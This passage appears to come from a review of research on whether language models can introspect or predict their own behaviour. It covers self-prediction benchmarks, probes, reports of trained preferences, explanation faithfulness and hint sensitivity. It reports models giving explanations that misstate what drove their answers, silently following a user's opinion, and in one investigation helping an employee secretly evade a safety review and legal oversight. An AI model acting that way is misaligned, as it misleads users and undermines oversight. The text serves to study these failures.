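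Lindsey proposes calling this ability self-modeling, self-knowledge or self-simulation, and keeping "introspection" for a model's access to its own current internal states. He finds Song and colleagues' definition more convincing than the lightweight one. His interpretation is plausible and explains why similar models predict each other well, since they have probably formed similar concepts. But he bases it on other people's experiments and did not test it. Testing it would require checking whether M1's lead is largest where the two models' concepts differ most.

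### Comparisons with untrained peers

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report a self-advantage in models that they had not trained to predict themselves. Their benchmark has 796 items in four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word of its own response, such as the third.
- It predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it will favor after reasoning step by step.
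- It sees one of its own responses and identifies which of several similarly worded prompts produced it.
- It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a new session of the same model has to guess the word.

Each model's score on its own behavior was compared with the average score of other models on that behavior. Models generally did better on themselves (p = 0.021), but the size of the advantage is hard to judge from the published results. The table's "Self Introspection" row averages 64.2%, and five of the ten models listed beside it have higher averages.

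This test is also much easier to pass than Binder and colleagues'. The outside models were not trained on the target's behavior, so they had little to base their predictions on except what they would do themselves. The average score of several such models is also easier to beat than the best score among them, and the researchers did not control for similarity between models. If each model gave its own answer regardless of whose behavior it had to predict, it would still tend to score highest when predicting itself.

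The researchers also used ethical dilemmas to compare a model's predictions with its immediate answers. They generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three AI judges disagreed most. A model responded to each dilemma ten times with written reasoning, and they averaged the probabilities it gave to the two options. They then asked it, without reasoning, either to answer immediately or to predict what it would conclude after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate answers were. Similarity between models cannot explain this difference, because the predictions and the immediate answers came from the same model.

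It also doesn't establish privileged access, since no outside model made the same prediction. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a different explanation. When asked for a prediction, Qwen3-32B drew on the text of the dilemma more broadly than when it answered at once. They conjecture that this produces a more careful analysis. If so, asking for a prediction may have improved the model's thinking about the dilemma without giving it any information about itself.

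Similarity between models could also explain a finding in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). The study tested whether a self-explanation, a model's own account of why it gave an answer, helps an observer predict what the model will do. Self-explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. But none of the other models came from the same family as the model being predicted, and an explanation from one that did might have helped just as much.

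### Does agreement between models hide privileged knowledge?

Agreement between models can also make an outside predictor look better informed than it is. If M1 and M2 usually succeed and fail on the same questions, signs of M2's success will also predict M1's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this agreement hides knowledge that only M1 has.

They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. They did not ask the models anything about themselves. One probe used the target's own activity as it read the question, and others used the activity of a different model reading the same question. The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with an outside model designed to represent the meaning of text. The tests covered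 three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

On the full sets of questions, the probes on the target's own activity had no reliable advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, probes on the target's own activity did better for all three models on all three factual datasets, but they still had no advantage for mathematics.

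Each score is an AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen question the target gets right above a randomly chosen one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows how much the target's own probe gained over the best outside probe on these disputed questions, in a version of the analysis that added the larger Qwen-3-32B.

| Target model | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
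|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues think this happens because each model retrieves facts from its own memory. Two models may have learned different facts about the same singer, while a long calculation is likely to be difficult for both. This seems reasonable, although their evidence is only correlational.

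The advantage is consistent but small. The reported gain of about 5% is a share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported figures imply an AUC of about 0.53 for its own probe and 0.50 for the best outside probe, so even the better probe was barely above chance. The choice of questions also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage, because on questions where the models' results are opposite, any sign that the outside model will succeed points to the wrong prediction about the target.

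The experiment therefore supports the limited claim that a model's internal activity contains some information about its factual knowledge that another model's activity lacks. The researchers' probes extracted this information, but the model itself might be unable to use it when asked whether it knows the answer.

### Privileged access without self-monitoring

Singh and colleagues argue that even a real self-advantage would not be enough to establish introspection in the strong sense, in which a system monitors its own internal states. For that, they require both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that a model's report depends on its internal states in a way that cues in the input cannot reproduce. Second-order computation means that the model has internal representations about its other representations, such as one that might amount to "my answer was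 a guess".

Many apparent successes fail the privileged access condition. In one type of experiment, researchers derive labels from a model's internal activity and test whether the model can learn to predict them from examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the initial numerical codes for the input words, and these classifiers matched or beat the models. The models could therefore have predicted the labels from the text, without using their internal activity.

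Self-simulation can satisfy the privileged access condition. When M1 works out internally that it would answer "Fuji" and reports the second character, the report depends on a computation in M1 that M2 cannot learn about from the prompt alone. But this need not be second-order computation, which would require M1 to represent the fact that *it was about to say* "Fuji". To report the character, M1 only has to represent the mountain's name and extract a letter from it. Using an internal state is not enough for introspection, because every computation in a language model does that. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its representation of the review's sentiment, and nobody would say that it is introspecting on that representation.

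Accurate reports can't show whether a model satisfies the second-order condition. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal signal passes a threshold. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything as its own state.

They apply the same reasoning to Lindsey's main experiment. He added a pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the internal activity of Claude models, then asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept about 20% of the time. Since the injection changes that activity directly, success meets the privileged access condition. But the models might only have detected that something was unusual.

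To check this, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its internal activity. They could not use Claude, so they tested open models instead. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often reported an injection in the new trials too. When given a third answer option for manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference. Singh and colleagues think that establishing introspection would also require evidence from inside the model of a separate monitoring process, but they don't conclude that models lack introspection.

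### The disputes that matter for forecasting

Someone who only wants to know what M1 will do can ignore whether it uses second-order computation and whether to call its ability "introspection" or "self-modeling". If M1 predicts its refusals correctly nine times in ten, that accuracy is the same whether M1 monitors its own states or only simulates its response.

The dispute about similarity affects which models to ask. If M1's advantage comes from resemblance, a close relative of M1 could predict M1's behavior almost as well, which would be useful if there were reason to doubt that M1 was answering honestly. Asking several models may be better still. Blandfort and Pawar found that the average of other models' predictions about *themselves* had a correlation of 0.35 with a model's measured behavior, compared with 0.24 for the model's own predictions.

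An experimenter looking for privileged access has good reason to exclude questions on which models agree, but a forecaster has to deal with every question. Across all the questions in Ashuach and colleagues' experiment, another model's internal activity usually predicted whether the target model would be right about as well as the target's own activity did.

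## Reporting how a choice was weighed: trained preferences and moral dilemmas

A model can use self-simulation to predict which of two condos it would choose without learning why. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) see this as the central limitation of Binder and colleagues' experiment, so in *Self-Interpretability* they tested whether models can report how heavily they weigh each feature of a choice.

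### Preferences made from random numbers

The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters, each of whom had one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differed in the same five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100, and the character chose whichever option had the higher score:

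score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Each *a* is the option's value on one attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the character's weight for that attribute. Suppose Macbeth's weights were +80 for floor area, −60 for ceiling height and 0 for everything else. A large condo with high ceilings (0.9 and 0.8) would score 72 − 48 = 24. A smaller one with low ceilings (0.5 and 0.1) would score 40 − 6 = 34, so Macbeth would take the smaller one. The training data contained 50 choices for each character, 5,000 in all, but not the weights.

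To check what the models had learned, the researchers then gave each model 50 new choices per character, each in a separate session, and used logistic regression to find the weights that best explained its answers. These learned weights correlated with the original random weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini.

Finally, the researchers asked each model to make another decision as the character but to report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. Since the model never wrote down a decision, it could not infer its weights from one. They asked ten times per character and averaged the answers, which correlated with the learned weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini.

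This result is interesting because the weights were random. Most people like large condos with high ceilings, so a model that said it did too would probably be right about its ordinary choices, even using only common sense. With random weights, a character is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and a model can't infer Macbeth's preference from Shakespeare. Common sense could still help a little, because the models had learned the weights imperfectly and might have kept traces of their ordinary preferences. The researchers therefore asked the same questions of the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices. The original models' answers had almost no correlation with the learned weights.

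### Training models to report their weights

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report weights accurately. They finetuned each model on the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The models were therefore never tested on weights they had been trained on.

A third experiment tested whether this training helped the models report preferences the researchers had not trained into them. For each of 100 new characters, the models made 100 decisions, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The researchers estimated the "native weights" behind these decisions and asked the models to report them.

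| Correlation between reported weights and those behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, reported by the original model | .10 | −.01 |
| Random weights, before training in reporting | .54 | .50 |
| Random weights, after training in reporting | .74 | .75 |
| Native weights, before training in reporting | .46 | .40 |
| Native weights, after training in reporting | .71 | .70 |

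For comparison, the highest correlation researchers have found between people's reported and actual weights is about .80. The models' reports are still far from exact. A correlation of .54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and a correlation of .74 means that they account for about 55%.

The results for native weights are harder to interpret because the argument from randomness no longer applies. A model's general idea of what Jean Valjean would want could determine both its choices and its report, and another model with the same idea could have guessed the weights just as well. Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning how to express a preference as a number between −100 and +100.

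None of the experiments included an outside predictor, so they don't measure a self-advantage. An outsider with a record of the model's choices could do better than the model, since the learned weights that served as the correct answers came from such a record. The usual test with two models would not work well either, because training a second model on Macbeth's choices would also give it Macbeth's preferences, and it could presumably report them about as well as the first model.

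### A stored description as an alternative

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Finetuning on Macbeth's choices might have separately made the model choose as Macbeth would and made it inclined to say that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. The model could then report accurately by repeating a stored description, without using whatever produces its choices.

The use of characters makes this explanation more plausible. A reader of a novel can learn a character's tastes from his actions and describe them later without using any self-knowledge. A model might similarly have learned what Macbeth likes from 50 examples of his choices.

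Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call the general problem "causal bypassing". Researchers often change something inside a model and check whether its self-report changes to match. In causal bypassing, the intervention produces the accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the state the report describes. They compare this to a person who correctly guesses that she is using a mental shortcut because she has read that people generally use it, not because she has noticed herself using it.

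The difference would matter in an unfamiliar situation. Training can't supply a stored description for every situation, and an old description may be wrong in a new one. A report that depends on the state itself is more likely to stay accurate.

Singh and colleagues say the random-weights experiment has strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but agree that stored self-knowledge could explain it. Lindsey is more favorable. He cites a related experiment in which researchers made a model risk-seeking using only a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to its internal activity, and the model was still aware of the new tendency. He takes this as a sign that such reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. This is some evidence against a stored description, because a single added pattern leaves little room to store one, but it isn't decisive. A pattern associated with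 risk might make a model both take risks and talk about taking them.

### Looking for a common source inside the model

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tried to settle the question by examining the network. They call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes. If a model's reports about its choices are grounded, they should depend on some of the same internal components as the choices themselves.

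The open-weight Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, were also trained on characters' choices. Models of every size learned to choose as the characters would, but only the largest began to report the new preferences with any accuracy. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their preferences.

The researchers then compared two saved copies of a more lightly trained 32-billion-parameter model. In the earlier copy, the weights behind its choices already correlated at .82 with the target weights, but its reports correlated at only .25 with the weights behind its choices. In the later copy, the correlations were .92 and .83. The model received no training in reporting between the two copies. A model can therefore act consistently on a preference well before it can describe that preference.

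Removing parts of the finetuning layer by layer showed that the later copy depended on layers five or six places earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a preference has to be stored early enough for the parts of the model that put information into words to use it. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model that had reported its preferences poorly when they trained all 40. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

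The researchers also built 32 pairs of models, training both models in each pair on the same choices by a single new character. Both models chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

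This is the best evidence so far that accurate reports of trained preferences share a source with the choices. However, every accurate reporter was built on the later copy of the 32-billion-parameter model and every inaccurate one on the earlier copy, so some of the difference in similarity may reflect other effects of the longer training. Even if choices and reports draw on the same stored preference, the model may not be observing itself as it decides. It might retrieve "Macbeth, ceilings, strongly negative" once to choose and again to answer a question.

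### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Researchers have no random weights to compare with a model's reports about its ordinary decisions. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) used a model's earlier choices to estimate which attribute drove each decision, then asked the model which had mattered most. Their estimates predicted new choices well, but the model named the estimated attribute only part of the time.

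In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues reason that an explanation that correctly describes how a model decides should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They test for this instead of estimating the weights. Unlike tests based on hints, theirs still works when a model ignores the hints, as recent models increasingly do.

They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets, with 1,000 pairs of questions from each. Six of the datasets ask for a yes-or-no judgment about a person:

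- whether a patient has heart disease
- whether a patient has diabetes
- whether a patient's breast cancer returned
- whether an employee will soon leave the company
- whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994
- whether a bank's customer opened a deposit account

The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes.

The model under test answers the first question in a pair and explains its answer. The second question, called the counterfactual, is a close variant. In the six datasets about people, it describes someone who differs in at most two features, such as a patient with higher blood pressure. A predictor, another language model, receives both questions and the first answer, and predicts how the tested model will answer the counterfactual. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers averaged the results over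 five predictors.

They call their measure Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

The numerator is the improvement in accuracy, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them, so the NSG is (82.05 − 72.50) / (100 − 72.50) = 9.55 / 27.50, or about 35%. In 1,000 predictions, errors would fall from 275 to about 180. An NSG of 100% would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means that they made predictions less accurate on average.

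The 18 models had NSGs between 11% and 37%. The smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest score, but among the commercial models size made no clear difference. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached 78%, compared with 36% for the model's explanations.

Some of the gain has little to do with the model's particular reasons. Without an explanation, the predictors often predicted that the model would change its answer when it didn't. GPT-5 mini, one of the predictors, made this mistake on 21% of the questions where the answer stayed the same, and on 13% when it saw explanations. Any confident defense of the first answer might have had a similar effect, whoever wrote it.

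### Self-explanations and other models' explanations

The researchers therefore replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer to the first question. They used only the three strongest models in each family. They also excluded predictors from the same family as either the tested model or the explanation's writer, so that a shared style could not improve the predictions.

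| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

(Some differences don't match the columns exactly because of rounding.)

Self-explanations did better in every family, and all five differences are statistically significant but small. Explanations by other models provided about 90% of the benefit. If the predictors are right about 72% of the time without an explanation, a gain of 1.7 to 4.3 points in NSG is roughly one extra correct prediction per 100.

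One pair of questions shows how the difference can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited her low salary and junior position given her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had been there longer and had a higher degree, and only GPT-5.2 changed its prediction. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's counterfactual answer when given that model's own explanation, but all five were wrong about both models when the researchers swapped the explanations.

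The example also shows that the comparison favored self-explanations. Sonnet had explained its own decision, and the predictors then received that explanation as if GPT-5.2 had written it. Unlike the outside models in Binder and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet had no record of the other model's behavior to learn from. The score for outside explanations is an average over all the eligible models, as in Naphade and colleagues' comparison.

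The researchers conclude that self-explanations contain information that an outsider can't derive from a model's inputs and outputs. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the predictors saw only one of the model's earlier answers. An analyst with GPT-5.2's answers about 1,000 employees could estimate how much length of employment affected those answers, perhaps more accurately than GPT-5.2 could.

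Several things besides introspection could have produced the gap, including similarity between models. Most of the models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that can read this text when it explains itself doesn't need to introspect. Written reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma models don't produce it and still had a small advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also kept their advantage when the researchers turned reasoning off.

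The order of the output may also matter. The models gave their explanation either before or after their answer, at random. When the explanation came first, it could have influenced the answer, making the two agree without any self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models may simply have learned facts about their own behavior during training. For example, training on long tasks might reward a model for knowing what it tends to do, because this helps it plan.

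### The moral dilemmas

The explanations helped least, and the self-advantage was smallest, in the self-driving car dilemmas. The average NSG for these dilemmas was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Self-explanations beat other models' explanations by 0.9 points, compared with 4.6 points for breast cancer. For all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models, explanations of moral choices made the predictors less accurate. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%.

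This could have several causes. The researchers warn that the datasets differ in difficulty and in other ways. They also had to construct the pairs of dilemmas differently, by changing how many of each kind of person would die. Some dilemmas also offer two outcomes that are equally bad by most moral standards. In one, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily" because it had to give an answer. That explanation may have been accurate, but it could not have helped anyone predict the next choice.

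The clearest failure involves a dilemma in which four people die either way. A car's brakes have failed. If the car continues ahead, it will hit a concrete barrier and kill its passengers, two male doctors, a male executive and another man. If it swerves, it will kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing the road on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead.

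The model explained that both options would cause four deaths, but that swerving would mean deliberately steering into people who were not in the car's path. It wrote that staying on course "is generally preferred over swerving" and that pedestrians deserve special protection even when they are crossing illegally. Its explanation did not mention gender.

The researchers then swapped the genders, so that the four women were in the car and the four men were crossing the road. Everything else stayed the same, including the number of deaths, the occupations and the red signal. Both of GPT-5.2's reasons still favored continuing ahead, but it chose to swerve and kill the pedestrians.

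Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, and in both versions both models chose the option that killed the men. Claude had justified its first choice by a principle of "not taking active measures to cause direct harm to others".

This pair of dilemmas is weak evidence that the models have a hidden preference for saving women, because the researchers picked it as an illustration and each model answered each version only once. A model that chose at random would continue in the first version and swerve in the second a quarter of the time, so some cases like this would occur by chance among 1,000 pairs. Repeating both versions many times would show whether gender made the difference. The case does show that a model can state a moral principle clearly and then abandon it where it applies equally well. This need not be dishonest, because a model that lacks access to what determined its choice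 may produce a reason that sounds right.

### How often explanations mislead

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors that read it are wrong about the counterfactual. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. These figures may overstate the harm done by the explanations, because they include cases the predictors would have gotten wrong anyway.

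In the questions about income, misleading explanations were more likely when the counterfactual changed a person's education or occupation, while changing race, sex or age made almost no difference. If the models were hiding prejudice, changing race or sex should have made misleading explanations more common. The researchers think the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

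Individual cases can still look suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation relied mainly on her being an executive and mentioned neither race nor marital status. But the model reversed its prediction for an otherwise identical woman who was Black and divorced. Since both features changed together, we can't tell from this case which one mattered.

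All these results come from choices between two options, mostly described by a short list of features. Karvonen and colleagues applied a similar test to unusual behavior and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, using five predictors of different strengths. Without special training, two Qwen models gave explanations that did not improve the predictions. After training, the models' explanations improved the accuracy of the weaker predictors but reduced that of the stronger ones, because the models gave confident and specific accounts that were often wrong.

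## Whether models know what swayed their answer: conflicting results with hints

A model's statement "I judged this on the merits" is a claim about what caused its answer. Researchers can test some such claims by changing the prompt, most simply by adding a hint.

Suppose a multiple-choice question includes the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and the model answers A. The researchers then ask the question again without that sentence. If the model now answers C, the professor's opinion changed its answer. If it still answers A, the opinion made no difference. The model has to say which would happen, and it can't tell from the fact that it agreed with the professor, because it agreed in both cases.

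The same test works for moral judgments. Karvonen and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In some versions, the user adds an opinion, such as being "pretty sure" that the poster did nothing wrong. If the model's verdict agrees with that opinion and reverses when the researchers remove it, the model is wrong if it says it judged the case on the merits. An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence that such a claim is true, because the verdict might depend on some other irrelevant detail, or the model might have relied on the user's opinion even though the facts alone would have led it to the same conclusion.

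Binder and colleagues found that models were clearly better than other models at predicting their own single responses, but found no such advantage in predicting sycophantic switches. Llama 70B predicted its own switches with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so its general ability could have hidden a small advantage for Llama, but there is no sign of a large one.

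### Explaining internal features and transplants

A year later, Li and colleagues reported privileged access in three tasks, the last of which used hints. In each task, they trained an explainer model to answer questions about a target model. The explainer could be a copy of the target or a different model.

The first task was to describe features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that tend to appear with a particular kind of text. If a pattern is strongest on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers inserted the pattern into the explainer's input in place of a word and trained the explainer to produce the description. They then used each description to predict where the pattern would be active in new text, and scored the description by the correlation between predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100. They also tested the explainers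 on whole internal states, which were not in the training data.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.5 | 12.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself much better than a model almost nine times its size explained it. But Llama-3-8B, its close predecessor, explained it nearly as well, as the similarity explanation predicts. The larger model also had to translate patterns from a network with a different internal format. When the researchers fitted a translation in advance, the larger model's scores rose to 45.2 and 33.8, which removed the gap on new features and much of the gap on whole states.

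Llama-3.1-8B also needed less training to explain itself. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score on one measure, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

In the second task, the researchers replaced part of the target's internal activity with activity from a different prompt, and the explainer predicted whether the target's answer would change and what the new answer would be. For example, the target would process "Paris is the capital of" with some of its activity replaced by activity from "Rome is the capital of". With Qwen3-8B as the target, Qwen got both parts right 64.0% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 54.1%. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%.

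Each model therefore predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, which rules out general ability as the explanation. However, both models kept an advantage even when the researchers withheld the transplanted activity from them (Qwen at 59.9% and Llama at 45.2%), so some of it must have had another source. A model may, for example, be better at predicting its own answers to factual prompts, whether or not it can detect anything about the transplant.

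### The hint task

For the third task, Li and colleagues took multiple-choice exam questions and added a line such as "Hint: A" to each, choosing the letter at random. The explainer received the question with the hint and had to predict whether the target's most likely answer would change without the hint, and what the answer would then be. The researchers adjusted the prompts so that the answer changed in about half the cases.

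Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in its answer in only 0.4% of cases. The table shows the results after training. All are percentages except the F1 score, which averages performance on the changed and unchanged cases so that a model can't do well by always giving the same reply. Random guessing would score about 50.

| Target | Explainer | Both parts right | Changed or unchanged (F1) | Answer without the hint |
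|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.6 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2 | 58.2 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | 33.1 | 59.4 | 48.3 |

Qwen's self-advantage is 62.7 − 14.6 = 48.1 points, and Llama's is 18.2 − 33.1 = −14.9 points. Qwen predicted both models better than Llama did, so its predictions were a better guide than Llama's own to how a hint had affected Llama.

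Li and colleagues still count this as a form of privileged access because each explainer did better on itself than on the other model. Qwen scored 62.7% on itself and 33.1% on Llama, while Llama scored 18.2% on itself and 14.6% on Qwen. Qwen simply being easier to predict would not explain both results, because Llama should then also have scored higher on Qwen than on itself.

But Llama had barely learned the task. It named the answer without the hint about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four options, and it got both parts right slightly less often after training than before. Its results therefore can't show which target is easier to predict. The hint task gives good evidence that Qwen could learn to predict how hints affect it, but only weak evidence that it had information a capable outsider would lack.

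### Finding the causes of unexpected behavior

Hints are a narrow test because the researchers plant the possible cause themselves and know in advance which behavior it might affect. Karvonen and colleagues wanted causes that nobody had planted, so they built an automated procedure called CHIVE to find them:

1. A model responds to tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with users, 30 times each.
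2. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, usually serves as the investigator. It reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior.
3. The investigator proposes possible causes and edits the prompt to test each one. It runs between 5 and 15 such experiments, measuring how often the behavior occurs in new responses.
4. A separate AI judge checks how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

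Edits to the function that returns random numbers isolated a cause of Gemma-3-27B's errors. The model misstated the function's range about 87% of the time when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but almost never when they were renamed "a" and "b". Renaming only "max" reduced the error rate to about 17%, and renaming only "min" reduced it to about 7%, so the model was reacting mainly to the two names together. With "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, it was wrong about 57% of the time.

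The investigator also tested explanations that turned out to be false. The surrounding code made no difference, since the error rate was about 93% when the function appeared alone. A comment explaining what the two inputs did lowered the error rate only to about 73%.

Some of the investigations concern a model's conduct. In one, the model had helped an employee secretly avoid a safety review and legal oversight. The investigator traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

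Karvonen and colleagues used the outcomes of the experiments rather than the written explanations, because many of the explanations were probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turned each outcome into a claim that a certain edit would change the behavior, and the model had to answer yes or no. The false claims were hard to dismiss because the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

### What the training transferred to

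The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behavior. They also trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from investigations it had run on itself, so any improvement in that model could not have come from copying a stronger investigator.

They then tested both models on hints, which the training had not targeted. For comparison, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same transcripts and questions. In every case the model's answer agreed with the hint, and in exactly half the hint had changed the answer. The table shows how often each predictor forecast that the answer would change without the hint.

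| Predictor | Moral verdicts, opinion mattered | Moral verdicts, opinion did not matter | Exam questions, hint mattered | Exam questions, hint did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
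| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

A perfect predictor would score 100% where the hint mattered and 0% where it did not. On moral verdicts, the untrained models gave the same reply every time, so their replies were uninformative. Training helped both models. Trained Qwen3-8B was correct on its moral verdicts about 86% of the time and Opus about 78%, but Opus did better in the other three comparisons.

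Qwen3-8B's lead on moral verdicts doesn't establish privileged access, because Opus had received no training on Qwen's behavior.

The models also improved on new claims from the CHIVE investigations, including claims based on conversations written by an automated tool for provoking bad behavior. On every set, their AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was within 0.03 of Opus's. So Opus, an outsider that read one transcript carefully, could predict the effect of an edit about as well as a model trained on tens of thousands of facts about itself.

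Access to internal activity did not help the outsider either. With Gemma-3-27B as the target, Opus had an AUC of 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each of three tools for reading Gemma's internal activity. This is weak evidence about what the activity contains, because the tools may miss some of it.

### Asking "why" instead

A user is more likely to ask "Why did you reach that verdict?" than about one particular edit. Karvonen and colleagues asked the models this kind of question and recorded whether they mentioned the user's opinion. Where the opinion had reversed the verdict, untrained Qwen3-8B mentioned it as a cause in 1% of cases, and untrained Qwen3.5-397B never did. Qwen3-8B had answered yes every time when asked whether removing the opinion would change its verdict, so the reasons it gave depended heavily on how the question was asked.

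The researchers trained separate copies of the models to write full explanations of their behavior. The smaller model's explanations cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where it had mattered and 82% of those where it had not. Opus's explanations cited it every time, so they did not distinguish between the two kinds of case. Only the larger Qwen model did better than chance, citing the opinion in 61% of the cases where it had mattered and 31% of those where it had not.

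These results are a reason to give little weight to an untrained model's statement that it judged a case on the merits. The two Qwen models almost always left the user's opinion out of their explanations, even when it had decided the outcome.

### No advantage in either direction

Karvonen and colleagues used their yes-or-no claims to test whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both models on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then did the same with an equal number of claims about Llama. On about 1,500 new claims about Qwen and 1,400 about Llama, the other model did as well as the model predicting itself.

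Li and colleagues had used the same two models in their hint task, so the difference must lie elsewhere.

| | Li and colleagues, hint task | Karvonen and colleagues, test with two models |
|---|---|---|
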